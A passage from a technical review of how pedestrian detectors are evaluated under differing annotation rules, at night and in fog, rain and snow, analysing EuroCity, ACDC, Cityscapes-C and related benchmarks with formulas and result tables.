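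In a crowd, a looser threshold can match a detection to the wrong person, since two boxes of the same size, 41 pixels wide and offset sideways by 20 pixels, already have an IoU of 0.34. It also accepts boxes that are badly placed because of visual effects such as blur or poor light. Giving all detections and annotations the same proportions and keeping the threshold at 0.5 is a more specific test of box shape, although it cannot correct differences in where the boxes are centred.

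Relabelling a sample is slower but more conclusive. Annotators relabel a few hundred test images under the training dataset's rules, and researchers score the same detections against both sets of labels. The images are identical, so any difference in score beyond normal annotation error comes from the rules. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) proposes a network that converts labels from several datasets to one dataset's conventions, including its box shapes and class definitions. This could reduce the work, but people would still need to check a sample of the converted labels.

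Braun and colleagues estimated the normal annotation error by having three people relabel 1,000 unobstructed EuroCity pedestrians. For people up to 200 pixels tall, the original box edges differed from the median of the new ones by less than 1.4 pixels on average. Changing from fixed to tight boxes moves each side edge by about 3.5 pixels for a median pedestrian 100 pixels tall, so a relabelled sample should show the difference clearly.

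Relabelling also exposes people whom the original annotators missed. Braun and colleagues looked through the false positives of their best Faster R-CNN at 0.3 FPPI and found 230 real pedestrians without a label. They estimated that 0.7% of the pedestrians in the test set had no label. But with roughly 12,000 daytime test images, 0.3 FPPI amounts to about 3,600 false positives, so around 6% of them were correct detections. Corrected labels can also contain errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts checked 200 randomly selected images with corrected labels and found three probable duplicate boxes.

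Researchers can remove another difference by ignoring riders, seated people, posters and reflections in both datasets, and applying the same height limit, before comparing scores. EuroCity has a separate class for depictions and reflections, which makes them easy to ignore. If a dataset lacks the necessary labels, the scores belong in separate columns. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* keeps results under different ignore rules separate instead of averaging them. It also separately counts the people that only one of two methods finds, because the total can stay the same even when the new method misses people the old one found.

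## Night and low light

Darkness removes information from images, so it is harder to correct for after recording than labelling rules, which researchers can handle by relabelling images or rescoring detections. According to research cited by Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, roughly 75% of deaths among vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, happen in darkness.

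Only about 15% of the images in the EuroCity street dataset were taken at night, and many other street datasets have almost no night images. *NightSteps* (2026) counted the night clips in two video datasets that researchers use to predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road. It found three among the 347 clips in JAAD and none in PIE.

### What darkness does to an image

Braun and colleagues found that their night recordings had low contrast, loss of colour and motion blur. A dark coat in front of an unlit wall may differ from it by only a few brightness levels, so the outline that a detector relies on almost disappears. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists severe noise as another problem. A camera that amplifies a weak signal also amplifies the random errors in that signal, which look like fine texture.

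Longer exposures cause motion blur. In EuroCity images, a person 25 metres away is about 100 pixels tall, so one metre covers roughly 150 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. A person crossing the road at that distance at 1.5 metres per second moves less than half a pixel during an exposure of 1/500 of a second, but about 7 pixels during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. The car's own motion adds to the blur.

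*WTEFNet* (2025), a paper on detecting objects in low light, lists glare from powerful headlights and street lamps as a further difficulty at night. Headlights may also light only part of a body. If they light just the lowest 80 centimetres of someone 1.7 metres tall and the detector draws its box around that part, the IoU with the full-body box is at most 0.47, so the person counts as missed and the box as a false positive.

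The camera's image processing can also change between day and night. Braun and colleagues recorded 16-bit images to capture strong differences in brightness, then compressed them to 8 bits with a logarithmic curve, using different settings for day and night. When a detector trained on the daytime images is tested on the night images, both the street lighting and the brightness curve have changed, and the scores do not show how much each contributes to any loss of accuracy.

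Darkness also affects the annotators, who cannot draw a box around someone they cannot see. EuroCity has about 2.8 ignore regions per night image and 1.9 per daytime image, although the number of labelled pedestrians per image is similar. Some of the people who are hardest to detect at night probably lie in these regions or have no label, so they never count as misses. For LLVIP, a night dataset with paired colour and thermal images, annotators avoided this problem by finding people in the thermal images.

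### The EuroCity day-night experiment

Braun and colleagues trained three Faster R-CNN detectors, one on daytime images, one on night images and one on a mixture, and tested each by day and at night. EuroCity has only about a fifth as many pedestrians at night as by day, so they cut the daytime and mixed training sets to the size of the night set. Each set had an estimated 21,000 pedestrians, based on the dataset's 60% training share.

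The table gives the LAMR on the reasonable subset:

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Night | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Day and night | 14.6 | 23.1 |

All the scores are worse than the 9.4 that the same detector reached with the full daytime training set, mainly because these training sets are much smaller.

The daytime detector's LAMR more than doubles after dark. Since a night-trained detector of the same design exists, the change splits into target difficulty and transfer loss:

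| Cross-condition test | Plain change | Target difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day→Night | +18.9 | +4.1 | +14.8 |
| Night→Day | +2.7 | −4.1 | +6.8 |

Nearly four fifths of the 18.9-point rise is transfer loss. The night images are only 4.1 points harder for a detector trained on them. Training the same network on examples of people in the dark, taken with the same camera, would therefore avoid most of the errors that the daytime detector adds at night.

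The drop of a few percentage points from day to night reported in the paper's conclusion applies to detectors trained for the conditions they face. A detector trained only on daytime images loses far more accuracy at night.

The loss in the opposite direction is much smaller, at 6.8 points. One possible reason is that night images include some well-lit people, under street lamps or in front of shop windows, while daytime images include hardly anyone who looks like a person in an unlit street. The experiment did not test this explanation.

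Each score comes from a single split of the data, whereas the West-East experiment used 20 repetitions. Standard deviations there ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 14.8-point loss, though it could account for a larger share of the 4.1-point target difficulty.

### Why the mixed training set falls short at night

The detector trained on a mix of day and night images does as well by day as the day-trained one, but is 4.5 points worse at night than the night-trained one. All three training sets are the same size, so the mixed set has fewer night images than the night set. The gap therefore doesn't show that adding daytime images harms a detector at night.

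Braun and colleagues did not give the share of night images in the mixture, but the scores suggest that they may have drawn it at random from the whole dataset. In that case, only about one pedestrian in six would come from night images. Their other experiments suggest that halving the training data raises LAMR by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. Cutting the night examples to a sixth would then raise LAMR by roughly 4 to 5 points at night, while the slightly smaller number of daytime examples would raise it by less than half a point by day. The measured differences were 4.5 points at night and 0.1 by day. An even mixture should have raised LAMR by between 1 and 2 points in both conditions.

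This estimate is rough because it applies a slope from larger training sets of daytime images and assumes that training on daytime images does not help the detector at all at night. Still, a mostly daytime mixture fits the scores better than an even split of day and night images. If the mixture was mostly daytime, a fairly small number of night images recovered 10.3 of the 14.8 points that the daytime detector had lost.

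A developer also has no reason to discard daytime images when adding night ones. Training sets of equal size are necessary for measuring the effect of light, but they make the mixed result a poor predictor of how well a detector trained on all the available images would perform.

### The same test with current detectors

In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the EuroCity validation images. They used two detectors trained on EuroCity's daytime images. One was YOLO26x, the largest YOLO26 model, and the other was a version of Cascade R-CNN with an HRNet backbone from Pedestron, Hasan and colleagues' software. For the night reference, they trained each detector further on the roughly 4,000 real night images.

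They gave LAMR in whole points, so each difference in the table could be off by up to one point:

| Detector and subset | Day-trained, tested by day | Day-trained, tested at night | Night reference | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, reasonable | 4 | 11 | 7 | +4 |
| Pedestron, small | 10 | 17 | 11 | +6 |
| Pedestron, heavily hidden | 24 | 31 | 22 | +9 |
| YOLO26x, reasonable | 4 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
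| YOLO26x, small | 11 | 17 | 13 | +4 |
| YOLO26x, heavily hidden | 22 | 36 | 28 | +8 |

On the reasonable subset, both detectors still have more than twice the LAMR at night that they have by day, much as Faster R-CNN did in 2018. The transfer loss, however, has shrunk from 14.8 points to 3 or 4. It has also shrunk relative to the reference's error, from 80% to roughly 40 to 60%, though rounding makes these percentages uncertain.

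The improvement could come from better networks, more training data, or both. The new detectors were trained on the full daytime set, which has about six times as many images as Braun and colleagues used for their daytime detector. YOLO26x had also been trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, before it was trained on EuroCity images. Training the same two detectors on 4,000 daytime images would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra daytime images.

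Losses are largest for heavily hidden people, at 8 or 9 points. When a parked car covers someone's legs, the detector can use only the head and upper body, which dipped headlights often miss. That would explain the larger losses, although George and colleagues did not examine individual errors by lighting.

The fine-tuned detectors were tested only at night, but a car needs a detector that also works by day. Continued training on night images may have raised their daytime error, which is worth checking because Braun and colleagues' night-trained detector lost 6.8 points by day.

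### Recall by distance

A single score for the night also doesn't show how far away the missed people are. Braun and colleagues therefore plotted recall, the share of people found, against distance. They used two Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained and tested on daytime images and the other on night-time images. They estimated each person's distance from the height of their bounding box, assuming that everyone is 1.7 metres tall, and smoothed the curves by averaging over everyone whose box was within 20 pixels of a given height.

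Recall normally rises as people come closer and fill more of the image. At night, it dropped again for pedestrians less than 8 metres away, who appear more than about 310 pixels tall. Braun and colleagues suggested that the recording car's headlights caused the drop, since they can turn the lower body into a very bright spot.

The suggestion is plausible but untested. Detectors might also miss nearby pedestrians because motion blur covers more pixels at close range, or because very tall boxes are rare in training, particularly in the small night set. If the headlights are the cause, recall should be lower for people directly in front of the car than for people at the same distance to one side, outside the beam. Researchers could check this with the existing labels by comparing recall for nearby pedestrians at different positions in the image.

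Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs 22 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time for a person within 8 metres. But when a car is moving off or turning slowly into a side street, this range matters most. The drop would barely show in LAMR, because few of the counted people are this close.

The day and night curves are less useful for comparing the two conditions because Braun and colleagues used all the training images for them. The daytime detector therefore had far more examples, which widened the gap between the curves.

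### The closed night leaderboard

The EuroCity Persons leaderboard ranks detectors separately for day and night. The night table has 6 entries, compared with 19 for day, and its latest entry dates from September 2021. SPNet leads both tables.

Four detectors appear in both tables under the same name and from the same team:

| Detector | Reasonable, day | Reasonable, night | Occluded, day | Occluded, night | All persons, day | All persons, night |
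|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNet with cascade | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Pedestrian2 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 24.4 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| SPNet with FPN | 5.5 | 9.0 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 16.5 | 17.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.1 | 20.1 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 25.1 | 35.8 |

These gaps are not transfer losses, because entrants could train on EuroCity's night images. The leaderboard does not specify which of the dataset's images they used. For the three detectors from outside the organising team, the score on the reasonable subset is only 1.5 to 3.5 points worse at night than by day. That is close to the 4.1-point target difficulty in the 2018 experiment, as expected if these detectors had been trained on night images.

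Faster R-CNN's error doubled at night, but some of the 10-point gap on the reasonable subset may come from differences in training. Its LAMR on occluded people was 38.1 by day and 70.1 at night, which suggests that the organisers used a different version at night, trained without heavily occluded people.

When the score covers all persons, the two best night entries do better at night than by day. This does not show that people are easier to detect in the dark, because the night images may contain fewer people who are tiny or almost completely hidden, or the annotators may have put more of them in ignore regions. Night images have more ignore regions per image, which fits the second explanation.

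### NightOwls and other night tests

EuroCity's night images all come from one camera and one labelling project. The best-known alternative is NightOwls (Neumann et al., 2019), a benchmark for detecting pedestrians at night. ACDC also has night images.

NightOwls contains no daytime images, so researchers cannot use it alone to compare day and night. George and colleagues decided against combining it with EuroCity's daytime images because the camera and labelling rules would change along with the light. Researchers could instead train one detector on EuroCity's daytime images and another on the same number of its night images, then test both on NightOwls. The camera and labelling rules would be new to both detectors, so the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the light in the training images.

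Bouzoulas and colleagues recorded night images in Helsinki and Espoo over two months in late winter and early spring. Their test set has about 1,400 images with 1,173 labelled pedestrians, from an area that does not appear in their training images. They tested YOLO11, RF-DETR (a transformer detector) and SAM3 (a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, here "person").

The table gives precision and recall at the threshold that best balances the two:

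| Detector | Additional training on Finnish night images | Precision | Recall | LAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | None | 59.6% | 15.4% | 81.5 |
| RF-DETR | None | 44.6% | 15.3% | 81.1 |
| SAM3 | None | 38.1% | 12.5% | 87.7 |
| YOLO11 | 441 images labelled by hand | 34.2% | 16.2% | 83.2 |
| YOLO11 | 51,483 images labelled by software | 61.3% | 20.8% | 75.0 |

The software detected people in images from a thermal camera mounted next to the colour camera, then copied the boxes onto the colour images. Training on these labels gave the best result, but the detector still missed almost four people in five at this threshold. Training on the 441 hand-labelled images made LAMR slightly worse, which suggests that a very small local sample is not always enough to adapt a detector.

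The Finnish LAMR of 75 to 88 is far worse than the 10 or 11 that George and colleagues' day-trained detectors scored on EuroCity's night images, but the two tests count different people. The Finnish score covers every labelled pedestrian, including many who are far from the car and look even smaller through the wide-angle lens. If the annotators consulted the thermal images, as LLVIP's did, the test may even include people who are invisible in the colour images.

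The Finnish test also has no daytime counterpart, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from darkness. Recording the same routes by day with the same camera would allow a comparison. The results do show that large general-purpose training sets do not make a detector reliable on dark streets with distant pedestrians.

*MobileOcc* (2025), which presents a dataset for mobile robots, reports a similar balance of errors. In a manual check of 300 images, recall fell at night while precision stayed high, so darkness caused many more missed people than false alarms. This can happen when confidence scores fall below a threshold chosen for daytime images.

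### Night braking requirements for cars

Regulators test whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in the dark. In the United States, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has adopted a standard that requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, by September 2029. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. In the European Union, all new cars and light commercial vehicles must have emergency braking that can detect vulnerable road users, according to Bouzoulas and colleagues.

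Such a requirement applies to the whole vehicle. A car may pass because its radar or a second camera detects a person the main camera's detector missed, or because its headlights are good. A car with an excellent detector may still fail if its brakes respond too late. Braun and colleagues pointed out that production cars combine detections with other sensors and track objects over time, so a detector's error rate on single images is not the car's error rate.

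The tests also use fixed scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction. They can show that a car brakes in those scenarios, but not how often its detector would miss people on a wet street full of headlights and shop windows. A manufacturer that changes its detector would still need separate day and night miss rates to find out whether the new version misses more people after dark.

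## Rain, fog and snow

Researchers have two ways to test detectors in bad weather. Some add artificial weather to clear images, which keeps the people and their labels the same, so any change in score comes from the altered picture. Others use images recorded in real rain, fog or snow. These include effects that are hard to imitate, such as spray, drops on the windscreen and people under umbrellas, but the streets and the people usually change along with the weather.

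### Cityscapes-C

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built Cityscapes-C from the validation images of Cityscapes, the source of the CityPersons images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, giving 75 damaged versions of every image. They adapted the corruptions from a benchmark for image classifiers, which sorts them into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and none of the 15 corruptions imitates rain.

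The benchmark measures how well a detector performs on corruptions absent from its training data, so developers must not train on the benchmark's corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues supplied four others for use during development.

The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). If *P*(*c*, *s*) is a detector's score on images with corruption *c* at severity *s*, then:

mPC = (1/15) × Σ over *c* of [(1/5) × Σ over *s* of *P*(*c*, *s*)]

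The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

On Cityscapes, *P* is average precision (AP), averaged over all object classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector therefore loses points for placing a box slightly worse as well as for missing an object. Michaelis and colleagues also made a corrupted version of COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. The table shows some of their results, with the loss in points calculated from their figures:

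| Detector (backbone) | Dataset | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% | 24.2 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Cityscapes | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31.1% | 25.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 17.9 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade (ResNeXt-101) | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

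Faster R-CNN keeps a third of its AP on Cityscapes, compared with half on COCO. Small objects, which are common in Cityscapes, probably contribute to the larger loss.

The three COCO detectors lose almost the same number of points, but their rPC ranges from 50% to 65% because they start from different clean scores. A higher rPC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a detector loses fewer points in bad conditions.

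An rPC of 33% is an average over 15 corruptions, 11 of which are not weather effects, and it gives the most extreme severity the same weight as the mildest. It therefore does not mean that a car's detector loses two thirds of its accuracy in bad weather.

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector loses. On a third dataset, PASCAL, Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to keep slightly more of their accuracy under corruptions that changed the pixel values more. Fog and brightness changes alter almost the whole image but leave its local structure intact, and they reduce accuracy much less than impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels.

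### Foggy Cityscapes

The software behind Cityscapes-C works on any photograph, so it has no information about how far away things are. Real fog hides distant people much more than near ones. To reproduce this effect, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, created Foggy Cityscapes with a standard optical model of daytime fog:

*I*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) + *L* × (1 − *t*(*x*))

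*t*(*x*) = exp(−β × ℓ(*x*))

*R* is the clear image at pixel *x*, *I* is the foggy one and *L* is the brightness of the fog. The transmission *t* is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance ℓ or the fog density β increases. Visibility is the distance at which *t* falls to 5%, which is 2.996/β.

Michaelis and colleagues tested their clear-trained Faster R-CNN at three densities. The visibility and transmission values in the table follow from the formulas:

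| β per metre | Visibility | Transmission at 25 m | Transmission at 60 m | AP | Share of clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | – | 100% | 100% | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 599 m | 88% | 74% | 30.2 | 83.0% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 78% | 55% | 25.1 | 69.0% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 61% | 30% | 18.7 | 51.4% |

In this model, fog multiplies the difference in brightness between a person and a wall at the same distance by the transmission. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 50 brightness levels in clear air, they differ by 15 at 60 metres in the densest fog.

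The model needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the distances from pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras, but the estimates had large gaps and errors. They divided each image into small patches of similar colour, fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable distances, and used these surfaces to fill in the other patches.

Some errors remained in the synthetic fog. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) reported that colour patterns from the clear images leaked into the transmission values and made the fog less realistic. It introduced a method that reduced this fault and better preserved the edges between objects at different distances. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) also described visible artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes. If the software assigns the wrong distance to a pedestrian's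 edge, it may add too much or too little fog there, and a detector could respond to that edge instead of to the person.

The labels come from the clear images, so they include people who are almost invisible in the fog. This makes the test stricter than one on real fog, where annotators might miss those people.

### Evidence from real weather

Michaelis and colleagues checked whether results on artificial corruptions also hold in real conditions. They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K images labelled as clear weather and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather from the same dataset. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. In a separate test, a detector trained on daytime images had an AP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

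The detector therefore lost almost no accuracy in rain. Michaelis and colleagues pointed out that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. They also selected the clear images by weather and did not mention removing night scenes. If the clear set contained more night images than the rainy set, the detector would score lower on it, and the comparison would understate the effect of rain.

The main evidence in "Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection" for a link between artificial and real conditions is that one change in training improved results in both. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks raised mPC on Cityscapes-C from 12.2 to 17.2, and raised AP on BDD100K by 0.4 in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night.

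These gains point in the same direction, but those under real-world conditions are small, and each comes from a single comparison. Training only on repainted images raised rPC on Cityscapes-C from 33.4% to 51.5%, but slightly reduced the share of daytime AP that remained at night, from 71.7% to 70.0%. Michaelis and colleagues also counted Foggy Cityscapes as a test of real-world conditions, although its fog is artificial.

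Cityscapes-C is reasonable for finding a detector's weaknesses, but there is little evidence that it predicts how much accuracy the detector will lose in real rain or snow. The BDD100K validation set had only 13 foggy images, too few to test the prediction for fog. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) also notes the shortage of fog in BDD100K and uses ACDC as a second source of real images.

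### Five detectors tested on ACDC

The ACDC dataset has 4,006 images from Switzerland, divided equally between fog, rain, snow and night (*ACDC*, 2021). In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues used some of these images to test five detectors that they had trained only on clear daytime images from BDD100K: YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m, YOLO11m, Faster R-CNN and DETR, all of which are older than YOLO26.

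The training and test sets contained the following numbers of images and persons:

| Dataset and condition | Images | Persons | Persons per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear, training | 12,424 | 16,784 | 1.35 |
| BDD100K, clear, test | 3,563 | 4,242 | 1.19 |
| ACDC, fog | 490 | 238 | 0.49 |
| ACDC, rain | 1,661 | 1,826 | 1.10 |
| ACDC, snow | 496 | 778 | 1.57 |
| ACDC, night | 487 | 829 | 1.70 |

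Mahin and colleagues listed 1,661 rain images from ACDC, but dividing the dataset's 4,006 images equally gives only about 1,000 per condition. Their rain set may contain duplicates or images from another condition. If it includes some of ACDC's clear-weather images, the rain results do not measure rain alone. Mahin and colleagues did not explain the difference, so the rain results are less certain than their large sample suggests.

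Mahin and colleagues measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for cars, buses, trucks and persons. They expressed the loss in each condition as a percentage of the clear-weather score:

Drop = max(0, 100 × (mAP in clear weather − mAP in the condition) / mAP in clear weather)

They also calculated a Weather Robustness Index (WRI), the mean mAP over the four ACDC conditions (fog, rain, snow and night) divided by the clear-weather mAP. A WRI of 0.75 means that a detector keeps three quarters of its clear-weather score on average. Night counts for a quarter of the mean, so the index reflects darkness as well as weather.

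### Results for persons

The class-by-class tables contain the results for persons. The table below gives AP as a percentage, with the Drop in brackets:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 53.2 | 46.3 (13%) | 38.8 (27%) | 48.4 (9%) | 31.1 (42%) |
| YOLOv8m | 62.7 | 56.1 (10%) | 47.6 (24%) | 55.9 (11%) | 40.6 (35%) |
| YOLO11m | 63.9 | 57.3 (10%) | 48.8 (24%) | 57.5 (10%) | 41.8 (35%) |
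| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 44.8 (9%) | 39.2 (21%) | 47.7 (4%) | 31.2 (37%) |
| DETR | 18.7 | 16.6 (11%) | 13.6 (27%) | 18.5 (1%) | 9.5 (49%) |

All five detectors lose the most accuracy at night and the second most in rain. In fog and snow, most lose around 10% or less. Because the detectors agree, a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain this order. But all five ran on the same test sets, so their agreement is little evidence that the order would hold on other images.

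In bad weather and at night, the detectors mainly miss more people. YOLO11m's recall for persons falls from 55% in clear weather to 45% in fog, 42% in rain, 47% in snow and 36% at night, while its precision stays between 72% and 81%. Recall is low even in clear weather, partly because the evaluation has no "reasonable" subset that excludes small or hidden people.

The fog result is based on 238 people. If a detector missed a group of ten in one image, its recall would fall by about 4 points, a large part of the measured 10-point loss. Mahin and colleagues also trained each detector with a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Another seed could change the smaller differences, such as the gap between 9% and 13% in fog.

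### Averages over four classes

In fog, all five detectors lose between 9% and 13% on persons, but the Drop in the average over all classes is zero for three detectors, 0.15% for YOLOv8m and 3% for DETR. For YOLO11m, better scores on buses and trucks offset the loss on persons, though the fog set contains only 23 buses.

At night, the averages overstate the loss for persons. YOLO11m's overall Drop is 54%, compared with 35% for persons. The overall figure is higher because the model's scores for buses and trucks fall sharply, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

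The study's largest Drop, 62.9%, is DETR's average over all classes at night. The percentage is high mostly because DETR was already weak in clear weather, with an mAP of only 28.0, which fell by 17.6 points at night. YOLO11m lost more points, falling by 36.5 from 68.2 to 31.7, but still scored three times as high as DETR at night.

DETR's low starting accuracy may reflect its training. Mahin and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for all five detectors, though the same settings do not suit every detector equally well. DETR's person scores are also inconsistent. AP as defined earlier cannot be lower than the product of precision and recall at any threshold. In fog, DETR's precision of 37.7% and recall of 52.5% imply an AP of at least 19.8, but the table gives 16.6. The figures may come from different evaluation settings, and they are a weak basis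 for judging transformer detectors in general.

The formula for Drop also replaces every improvement with zero, which hides useful information. Faster R-CNN's mAP rose by 7% in fog, from 55.9 to 60.0, but its Drop is zero. Fog does not make objects easier to see, so the rise suggests that the foggy test images were easier in other ways, perhaps because their vehicles were larger or closer. Replacing improvements with zero does not affect the results for persons, which fell in every case.

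The WRI has the same weakness as rPC, because a low clear-weather score raises it. Faster R-CNN has the best WRI, 0.80, and YOLO11m has 0.75, but YOLO11m has a higher AP for persons in every condition, including at night (41.8 against 31.2). Applying the WRI formula to persons alone gives values between 0.77 and 0.82, so all five detectors keep a similar share of their accuracy on persons.

### Confidence scores in bad weather

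Mahin and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores matched how often detections were correct. They sorted the detections into bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |share correct − mean confidence|

If a detector gives the boxes in a bin an average score of 0.8 but only 60% of them are correct, that bin's gap is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated detector has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

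| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The YOLO detectors have a low expected calibration error (ECE) in all conditions, and it is even lower at night than in clear daylight. This doesn't make them reliable at night, because ECE covers only the boxes a detector produces and is unaffected by the people it misses. At night, YOLO11m has an ECE of 0.014 but a recall of 36% for persons.

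Many low-scoring candidate boxes can also lower the ECE. If most boxes score near zero and are wrong, they count as well calibrated, even if the few high scores are misleading. An ECE computed only for person detections that score above the operating threshold would be more relevant to braking.

### Weather and the change of dataset

Moving the detectors from BDD100K to ACDC changed the country (from the United States to Switzerland), the camera and the labelling project as well as the conditions, but Mahin and colleagues attributed the losses solely to the conditions. ACDC's annotators labelled individual pixels, so a box made from their labels encloses only the visible part of a person and may not match the boxes that the detectors learned from.

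The results of Michaelis and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could matter, because they tested weather within BDD100K. Both teams used Faster R-CNN and averaged over several classes:

| Condition | Loss within BDD100K | Loss in BDD100K→ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.7% | 19.2% |
| Snow | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Night | 28.3% | 50.4% |

The losses in rain and at night are much larger when the dataset also changes. The change of dataset may explain some of the difference, but the teams also used different classes and IoU thresholds, and the rain in BDD100K is often mild, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

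Experiments in *ACDC* on labelling every pixel of a street scene provide better evidence. They test several versions of a network called DeepLabv3+, one trained on clear images from Cityscapes and others each trained on a single ACDC condition. The score is the overlap between predicted and annotated areas, averaged over 19 classes.

| Training images | Tested in fog | Tested in rain | Tested in snow |
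|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The target-trained reference is the network trained in the test condition. Compared with it, the networks trained in a different kind of bad weather lose 3.5 to 11.4 points, and the Cityscapes network loses 23.0 to 28.5 points.

Much of the larger loss could therefore come from the move to another dataset. Training in one kind of bad weather may also help in the others, for example because fog, rain and snow all reduce contrast. To distinguish between these explanations, one could train a network on clear ACDC images and test it in fog. If it did nearly as well as the network trained in rain, the change of dataset would be the main cause.

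The same experiments suggest that persons are hard to recognize in fog even for networks trained in fog. The networks trained and tested in the same condition scored 53.5 for overlap on persons in fog, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. *ACDC* attributes the low score to weak contrast and the small size of distant figures. Mahin and colleagues' fog set contains only 238 persons, so a shortage of people in the foggy training images may also have contributed.

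### Clear images of the same routes

To isolate the weather, researchers need clear images from the same roads, taken with the same camera and labelled by the same rules. They could then split the loss in rain into two parts, where *P* is the AP of a detector trained on clear BDD100K images:

*P*(BDD100K clear) − *P*(ACDC rain) = [*P*(BDD100K clear) − *P*(ACDC clear)] + [*P*(ACDC clear) − *P*(ACDC rain)]

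The first bracket is the effect of changing the dataset in clear weather, and the second is the effect of rain on the same routes. Mahin and colleagues measured the sum of these two effects but did not measure each one separately.

ACDC was designed to allow such comparisons, at least for places. Each of its 4,006 images in bad conditions has a counterpart that shows the same scene in normal conditions, and 1,503 of these counterparts now have pixel labels. Researchers can derive boxes from those labels and so compare up to 1,503 pairs. If the labelled counterparts are spread evenly across conditions, each condition has about 375 pairs, and the pairs for fog may include fewer than 200 persons.

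The paired clear and bad-weather images show the same streets but different people, because they were taken at different times. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports higher detection scores on some of ACDC's bad-weather sets than on its clear set, because the clear images had more small and difficult objects. Subtracting one score from the other would then suggest that bad weather improves detection.

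Some of this difference in size may come from the labelling. Annotators can see a small figure 80 metres away in clear air but perhaps not in fog. ACDC's annotators could consult a clear-weather image of the same place for each foggy one, which helps them label kerbs and buildings but not a pedestrian who was there only in the fog. As at night, detectors aren't penalised for missing unlabelled people, so the fog score may overstate the detector's accuracy.

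A fairer test would compare people of similar pixel height and visibility in the clear and bad-weather images. For example, researchers could calculate recall separately for people 50 to 100 pixels tall and for those over 100 pixels, then average the two results with the same weights in both conditions. This would remove most of the effect of different distances, although it could not account for people who were not labeled.

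Even a carefully matched comparison would measure only how much worse the detector does in rain. To find out how much of that loss training could prevent, researchers would also need to test a detector trained on rainy images from the same dataset. Artificial fog can complement both measurements. Adding it to an image leaves every person in place, so researchers can increase its density step by step and see at what distance a detector begins to miss people.

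## Crowds, occlusion and small figures

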